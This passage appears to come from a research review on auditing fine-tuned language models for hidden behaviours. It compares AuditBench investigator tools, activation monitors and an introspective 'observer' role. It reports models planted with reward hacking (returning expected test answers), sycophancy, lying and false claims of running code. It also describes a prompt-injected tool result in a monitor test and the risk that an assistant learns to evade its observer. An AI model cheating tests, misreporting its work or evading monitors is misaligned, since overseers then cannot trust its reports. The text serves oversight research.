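| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Each group has 14 models, so over the whole benchmark the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. Even the gain of 6.7 points in the first group is uncertain. It would be just under two standard errors if all the runs were independent, but runs on the same model are not.

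The tools also differed in how well they worked, which the average doesn't show. Honesty steering scored 11 points below the default in that first group, so the other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and confession steering were the strongest, while the logit lens and SAEs helped little on any group. The researchers had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models. All 12 were trained against confession with SFT, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on the KTO models.

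The scaffolded tools did much better overall, but this doesn't show that black-box access is superior. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. These models had learned to predict documents about themselves, so asking them to continue a document was particularly good at exposing what they had learned. The tool's overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations.

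Scaffolding also gave the investigator more replies to work from. One large call could return 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, and none of this counted towards the 25,000-token limit. Without scaffolding, the same three black-box tools did no better than the default, and about as well as the average white-box tool. No white-box tool in the benchmark had a helper model write new test prompts, so the results can't show whether scaffolding would have helped white-box tools as much.

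### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten guesses, or asked a judge that knew the answer whether the output contained strong evidence. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Investigators often don't use a good tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never called it. When investigators had prefilling, they often made the model start with words it would probably have said anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

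Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found the model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default investigator, but found its concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem because the steered models claimed misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed these leads.

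The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

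White-box tools clearly helped in one case, an SFT-trained model that opposed AI regulation. The default investigator discovered this opposition in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAE features about regulation and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15. The activations contained useful information, but the investigator could also find the behaviour without them.

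Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. It might also think of better questions and need the tools less.

### What AuditBench leaves out

The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools take no parameters. Each returns readings from the same 50 prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?", rather than from the investigator's conversations. The oracle tool also uses the same question for every activation. An investigator that noticed something odd at turn 6 couldn't use these tools to check what the model was representing there.

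Steering is a partial exception, because the investigator can continue both the steered and the unsteered conversation. None of the tools compares the audited model's activations with the reference model's. But another agent gained a large advantage over a black-box agent by using such a comparison, the one behind the Activation Difference Lens.

These limits matter most for behaviours that build up. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, and another becomes more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

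None of the 14 behaviours requires tool use. Some involve code, such as faking solutions or writing reward functions with a loophole, but a model can write such code in an ordinary reply. A few training conversations may still have included a simulated computer with files and email, because the prompt for inventing training scenarios allowed one.

The researchers also found a side effect of fine-tuning that they had not planted in their models. They found it through text, by having a language model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for unexpected behaviour. In 2,240 of the transcripts, about a fifth, the audited model went on to write the user's next message in its replies. All but 5 of these transcripts came from KTO-trained models. The cause was a bug that had put user messages where assistant replies belonged in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. The researchers corrected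 the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, so in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviours that arise in ordinary models. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names were probably the cause.

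An automated pipeline collected many such cases, mostly from real chatbot conversations, with about 9% from agent transcripts. For each case, an investigator model edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The researchers turned the results into claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less.

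A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and claim and estimated the chance that the claim was true. In some versions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, and after the researchers used another model to tune the prompts and settings overnight.

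The predictor did use the tools' output. Sometimes the output revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but at other times it misled the predictor. It nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never the connection between them. Among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

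Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better on narrowly fine-tuned models. If a model has a secret word, an oracle can find a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the conversation, and the auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In Gemma's case, however, the cause of the mistake was in the prompt. This fits the idea that activations are most useful when they contain information about the weights that the transcript lacks. But the predictor had no access to Gemma's weights, so the tools could in principle have helped by showing how Gemma interpreted the prompt.

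Supporters of these tools often say they are best for suggesting hypotheses, which auditors then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where an autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, badly translated training data had made Claude reply in Russian. Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from only a description of the behaviour. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced the details they included.

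The researchers didn't let the predictor change prompts or activations, because it could then have run the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. A real auditor can run such experiments, and 30 replies to an edited prompt would usually answer the question. The test is a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Because the test used ordinary models, it gives only indirect evidence about hidden effects of fine-tuning.

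### Do the original activations matter?

A monitor could use the activations from the original run or have the same model reread the transcript later. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much is lost by rereading. They showed models online posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, and added a hint suggesting an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The test included only cases where the model had given the hinted answer, so the monitor couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the hint had changed it.

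The monitor was a small adapter that switched on only after the model had answered. It could read the stored activations from the exchange but couldn't affect them. The researchers trained separate monitors on the original exchange and on three altered versions. One paraphrased the post, another put the exchange into a single user message, and the last added a system prompt explaining that the exchange was a replay. The researchers also tried a much simpler predictor, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. A transcript shows which answer the model gave, but not whether that answer's probability was 51% or 99%.

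| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Exchange in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original exchange | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations were best for every model, but their lead over the best altered version was at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the lead was about 0.004, with a 95% interval that included zero.

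The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the post changed the answer the model gave without the hint, which reversed the correct label. These cases made up about 17% of the test cases for Qwen3-14B. All the predictors did worse on them, and the AUROC of the log-probability difference was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor that read the original activations had the highest average for all four models, often by a larger margin than before. In these cases the model's behaviour depends on wording details that a reader would probably consider unimportant.

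The researchers also tested two of the models on a simple agent task. The agent used a tool to retrieve a proposed code change, and the result contained a hidden instruction to accept it. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without that instruction. The original activations again worked slightly better than the altered versions, but for Gemma 4 12B the log-probability difference worked better than both.

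All three altered versions use the same model's activations, so the experiment doesn't include a comparison with a monitor that reads only text. It does support replay as a method, because the researchers recreated the "original" activations by running the recorded tokens through the model again. In a separate check, these worked almost as well as activations saved during a live run. However, the researchers replayed each run only through the model that had produced it, and they weren't auditing fine-tuning in any of the models.

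In a preliminary test that is also relevant to fine-tuning, the researchers added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it from them as the model gave its answer. They chose between the two at random so that the text contained no clue, and their monitor learned to tell which they had done. Such a monitor can therefore detect an internal change that leaves no trace in the transcript, at least when it has labelled examples of that change.

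### Training a model to report on itself

Another way to use a model's internals is to train the model to answer questions about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" role added to Qwen3.6-27B alongside the usual user and assistant roles. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the assistant's activations from the conversation, but it refers to the assistant in the third person.

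The researchers rewarded the observer for accuracy, checking its answers against what the assistant did. In some training examples, the observer had to predict facts about the assistant's next reply. In others, a hidden system prompt had given the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the reply. In later exercises, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt. Throughout, they also trained the assistant to keep answering as it had before.

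The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour it had not trained on, including sycophancy, lying under pressure, falsely claiming to have run code, and cheating on programming tasks.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| More capable external model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
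| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

These scores come from the probabilities the models gave to each answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason first, the observer scored 0.823 and an external model that read only the transcript scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that stating a single percentage after reasoning gives a coarser score, which could explain part of the drop. The cheating test had only 40 cases, so its result is imprecise.

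The researchers trained two larger models on the observer's training data to test whether access to the assistant's weights mattered. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that the observer benefits from privileged access. But both scored far below the external monitor in the table, which had no such training. The training may have worked badly on those two models, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether access to the weights helps.

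Karvonen and colleagues made a more balanced comparison and found no such benefit. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would change each model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. These models were smaller and the task was different, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Observer training also made the assistant easier to monitor by other methods. For example, asking it follow-up questions after this training reached an AUROC of 0.892. This is useful for a developer but a problem for an auditor, because training an observer changes the model under audit. If the auditor instead trains the observer before the fine-tuning under audit, that fine-tuning could damage the observer, as it can damage a probe.

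A hidden disposition might also affect the observer directly, since it shares weights with the assistant. The researchers consider this plausible. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. They didn't test the observer on models with hidden objectives. If a disposition rarely appears in the assistant's replies, the observer's training data would also contain few examples of it.

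### A fair comparison

To measure the value of internal access, researchers should give the same auditor the same transcripts and budget, with and without readings from the model's activations. The test by Karvonen and colleagues comes close to this design, though it used ordinary models. Both versions of the predictor read the same transcript, and the version with tools did no better despite having more resources, which makes the result more convincing. AuditBench uses fine-tuned models, but its tools differ greatly in how much extra text they provide, and its activation readings come from fixed prompts.

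An experiment on a fine-tuned agent could have three conditions.

| Condition | What the auditor gets besides the transcripts |
|---|---|
| Text only | Extra questions and model runs that cost as much as the activation readings |
| Internal access | Readings from the fine-tuned model at turns or steps the auditor chooses |
| Control readings | The same kind of readings, but from the reference model as it replays the same text |

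The auditor shouldn't know which kind of readings it has. If it does equally well with either kind, the readings may have helped by restating the transcript or suggesting general ideas, but did not reveal what fine-tuning changed. If the auditor does better without any readings, the tool is probably distracting it, as honesty steering did in AuditBench.

The budget should include the tokens that the audited model and any helper models generate, as well as the compute used for activations. Training a verbalizer can take a lot of compute, so the researchers should report that amount separately and say how many audits could use the same verbalizer. They should also put similar effort into improving the text-only tools, because otherwise the comparison may only show which tool received more work.

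The models should include some with traits that appear only after several turns or when the agent has tools, because reading activations during the run could matter most in those cases. Repeated runs on one model don't replace a variety of traits. With 14 unrelated traits, an auditor with internal access would have to do better on at least 11 for the probability of such a result by chance to be below 3%. In AuditBench, activation oracles and confession steering each beat the default investigator on 8 of the 14 behaviours. If a tool made no difference and there were no ties, it would do at least that well about 40% of the time.
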